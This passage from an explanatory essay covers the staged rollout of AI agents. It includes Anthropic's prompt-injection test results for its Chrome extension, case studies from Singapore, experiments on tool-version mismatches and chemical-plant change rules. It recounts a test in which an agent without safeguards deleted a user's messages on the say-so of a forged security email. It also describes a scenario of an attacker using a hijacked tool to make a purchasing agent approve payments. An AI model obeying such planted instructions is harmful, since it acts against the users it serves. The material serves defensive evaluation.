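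Before the pilot, Anthropic's testers tried 123 attacks based on 29 scenarios. These attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one, the testers used an email claiming that the security team wanted the user's messages deleted, and the agent without safeguards deleted them without asking. The testers used an experimental autonomous mode with fewer confirmations, so the rates may have been lower for users who kept the normal settings.

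Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without complete protection. That description is fair for a user whom an attacker has targeted, especially if the attacker can try more than once. The pilot's small size limited how many people were exposed but didn't lower each person's risk.

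The pilot was also too small to measure attacks well. Suppose one task in 10,000 exposed Claude to a planted instruction and 11.2% of those attacks worked. If the 1,000 users each gave Claude three tasks a day, there would be about one successful attack a month, and the victim might not notice it.

In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max users. By then it had a different test, in which an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment:

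| Model | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the safeguards, since changing only the model from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 reduced the attack success rate by about three percentage points. Anthropic said that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk. For a later model, Opus 4.8, an Anthropic help page lists a rate below 0.08% against a combination of known attack techniques.

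Anthropic made the extension generally available in August 2026. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that every attack in an older test had failed against Anthropic's newest models, so the company replaced the test with one that uses stronger attacks from professional testers. With the latest safeguards, no attack in the new test succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Against Fable 5, 0.3% succeeded, all in low-severity scenarios.

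The new test also gives a reason to doubt the low attack success rates from older tests. In the new test, attacks on Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards available in November 2025 succeeded 16.7% of the time, about twelve times the 1.4% Anthropic reported that month. Stronger attacks are probably the main reason for the difference, though the tests also differed in other ways, including how the model reasoned. Later tests could show that the zeros from 2026 were also too low.

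Anthropic moved the extension from beta to general release and relaxed its permissions at the same time. Claude now approves actions it judges safe, after a separate classifier checks them against the user's request, though users can go back to approving actions themselves. If successful attacks increased after the release, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was an influx of new users or the loss of human approval. The cause would have been clearer if Anthropic had made the two changes separately.

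The rollout is a good example of how to stage a risky tool, but it provides little evidence of how many failures staging prevents. In its announcements, Anthropic gave results only for simulated attacks, and didn't report how many real attacks users met, how often Claude made ordinary mistakes or which faults only the pilot revealed. The pilot may well have been useful. Anthropic argued that internal tests can't reproduce how people really browse, and it now trains its models on attacks found by monitoring real use as well as those from its testers.

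### Other rollouts in 2026

Singapore's government added case studies to its guidance on agents in May 2026. A summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, describes how GovTech, which builds the government's digital services, introduced coding agents. In the first phase, GovTech limited the agents to its own staff and to low-risk systems, and allowed no external MCP tools. During that phase, it set up central logging, tested the agents against attacks and built a way to connect approved tools safely. It also fixed early technical problems and reduced the burden on the people approving the agents' actions.

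Dayos, a business software company, staged the rollout of its support agent by type of action. The agent resets passwords by itself, and staff audit those resets every two weeks. For riskier fixes that are only partly reversible, it proposes a solution and waits for approval. It can't change anyone's permissions.

GovTech's approach is more relevant to new tools because it separated the agent's risks from those of the tools it would later use. But neither case study includes failure counts, and governments and companies are unlikely to present their failures as examples of good practice.

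### Calls that change meaning during a rollout

A rollout can also cause failures itself. An agent's tool call contains the tool's name and arguments, but not the version of the tool that the model read about. If an operator switches versions while a call is waiting for approval, the new version may handle the call differently and take an action that the person didn't approve.

Kim and Kang, who compared two GitHub servers and showed this happening after a rollback, also tested several other ways it can occur. In one experiment, a model running on OpenAI's servers called a made-up tool without naming a recipient, because the tool's description gave a default. The researchers changed the default while the call waited for permission. In all 12 trials, the call went to the new recipient, which the model had never chosen.

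Gradual rollouts create a further problem, because old and new versions run side by side. The researchers put two old and two new GitHub servers behind software that chose between them without looking at the request. Whenever a model had read the new description and its call went to an old server, a request meant to create a private repository asked for a public one. If a fraction $q$ of the servers are new, and each request goes to a random server, the chance of this mismatch is

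$$q(1-q)$$

The chance of a version mismatch is about 1% when 1% of the servers are new, and peaks at 25% when half are. The middle of a rollout can therefore be riskier than either end. Keeping each conversation on one version removed the mismatch in the experiment. Stating explicitly that the repository should be private kept it private, whichever server received the call.

Pinning each waiting call to its original version is safe, but the call fails if that version is no longer running. Kim and Kang compared the alternatives using six approved calls to a GitHub server that they had since shut down. Three calls stated that the repository should be private, and three relied on the default. Pinning blocked all six. Sending them to the older version completed all six but made three repositories public. Kim and Kang's system checked what the other version would do with each call, then completed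 the three safe ones and blocked the rest.

Their system needs an expert to describe how each tool behaves, and six calls are far too few to show how reliable a tool is. The experiments show that the problem occurs in real software, but not how common it is. Knight Capital's staff made a similar mistake when they restored old code while customers' orders still carried the new flag.

The shop could avoid most of this with simpler precautions. Its agent should state every value that matters, including the amount and currency, instead of relying on defaults. Staff should complete or cancel pending refunds before switching versions or switching back, and require fresh approval for any that remain.

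### What chemical plants must do before a change

Chemical plants have had legal rules about changes for more than 30 years. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA (1992), issued a standard for processes that use highly hazardous chemicals, known as 1910.119. It took effect on 26 May 1992 and requires management of change, meaning a formal review before a modification goes into use. The text of the OSHA standard lists five things that employers must consider before any change. Each has an equivalent for the refund tool:

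| What a plant must consider | Equivalent for the refund tool |
|---|---|
| Technical basis for the change | Why the shop needs the tool and how it works, including the unit for amounts |
| Impact on safety and health | What could go wrong, including in combination with existing tools |
| Changes to operating procedures | New instructions for the agent and for staff |
| Time period | When the change starts and, for a trial, when it ends |
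| Authorization | Who has to approve it |

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before start-up, and update the plant's safety information and procedures.

A second rule requires a pre-startup safety review for new plants and significant modifications. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the employer must confirm that the equipment matches its design, adequate operating and emergency procedures are in place, and workers have finished their training. The employer must also confirm that any new plant has had a hazard analysis and resolved its recommendations, and that any modified plant has met the management-of-change rules.

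The management-of-change rules don't apply to "replacements in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one. These are hard to recognise in software, because two versions of a tool can share a description and behave differently, as DBHub's did. A team that adopts this exemption should apply it only to tools whose behaviour it has retested.

It is hard to know how well the rules work because they applied to all covered plants, leaving no obvious group of similar plants to compare them with. The accident records described earlier are discouraging but inconclusive. Duguid found that the share of major incidents involving modifications had not fallen, but plants may have made more changes over the years, and nobody records the accidents that a review prevents. The heat exchanger in Geismar burst 21 years after the standard took effect, so a legal duty to review changes evidently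 doesn't guarantee that plants will find and remove every hazard.

The main reason to copy the rules is therefore that they address known causes of failure. A review of how the old software would handle the reused flag might have saved Knight Capital. A small shop could easily spare an hour for the five questions.

### What public guidance asks

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It asks operators to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. When an agent gets a new tool, several of its recommendations apply:

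- Check that the tool comes from a trusted source, and allow only approved tools and versions that staff regularly verify.
- Test the agent again when its tools, model or access to resources change.
- Increase access in phases, and reduce it again after failures.
- Require human approval for high-impact actions, and let designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary.

One of its scenarios describes a purchasing agent whose owner checked its permissions only when it was first deployed. An attacker later takes over a low-risk tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's broad permissions to change contracts and approve payments. Reviewing only the new tool would not have been enough, because the danger came from the agent's existing permissions.

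Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, advises operators to consider whether an agent can only read or also write, and how easily staff could reverse its actions. Staff can easily undo a scheduled meeting but not an email to an outside party. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also recommends a gradual rollout with real-time monitoring.

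Both documents are sensible and agree on the main points, but neither specifies how many tasks or what failure rate would justify moving to the next stage. An operator who expanded after ten tasks without a failure would be following the advice to expand in phases, but would have ruled out only failure rates above about 26%.

### What caution costs

Human approval takes time and becomes less reliable with repetition. If checking a refund takes 30 seconds, checking the shop's 200 weekly refunds takes 100 minutes. If 1% of them are wrong, staff will approve 99 correct refunds for each one they should reject. IMDA warns that people tend to trust an automated system too much when it has performed well. A successful early stage can therefore make reviewers less careful just as the agent starts handling larger payments.

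The shop can measure this by mixing a few deliberately wrong refunds into the queue and using software to block their payment. If staff approve four out of ten, human review is stopping only about 60% of such errors. The shop could then ask staff to review fewer refunds more closely, for instance only those above $20 and a random sample of the rest.

Another option is to let software approve routine actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and examined five commercial agents. It found that commercial products tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests. Users can't always control those guardrails. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, combines permission requests with automated monitoring. According to Rajah & Tann, it explains complicated commands in plain English when it asks for approval, and its monitoring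 can send a suspicious command back to the user even if the user approved it in advance.

Delaying a tool that would prevent failures also does harm. The refund checker described earlier reduced the share of mishandled refunds from 2% to about 1.3%, which would prevent about 1.4 errors a week at the shop. Waiting 15 weeks to test it on 3,000 refunds would lead to about 21 more errors.

The shop needs less evidence than that, because it only has to show that the checker blocks fewer than about 1.2% of correct refunds, the break-even rate from the earlier example. If the true rate is 0.5%, the shop would expect about four wrong blocks among the 800 refunds it handles in four weeks. That result would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.2%. Waiting that long would result in about six errors. A tool that can empty the shop's account needs much stronger evidence, or a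 cap that prevents this.
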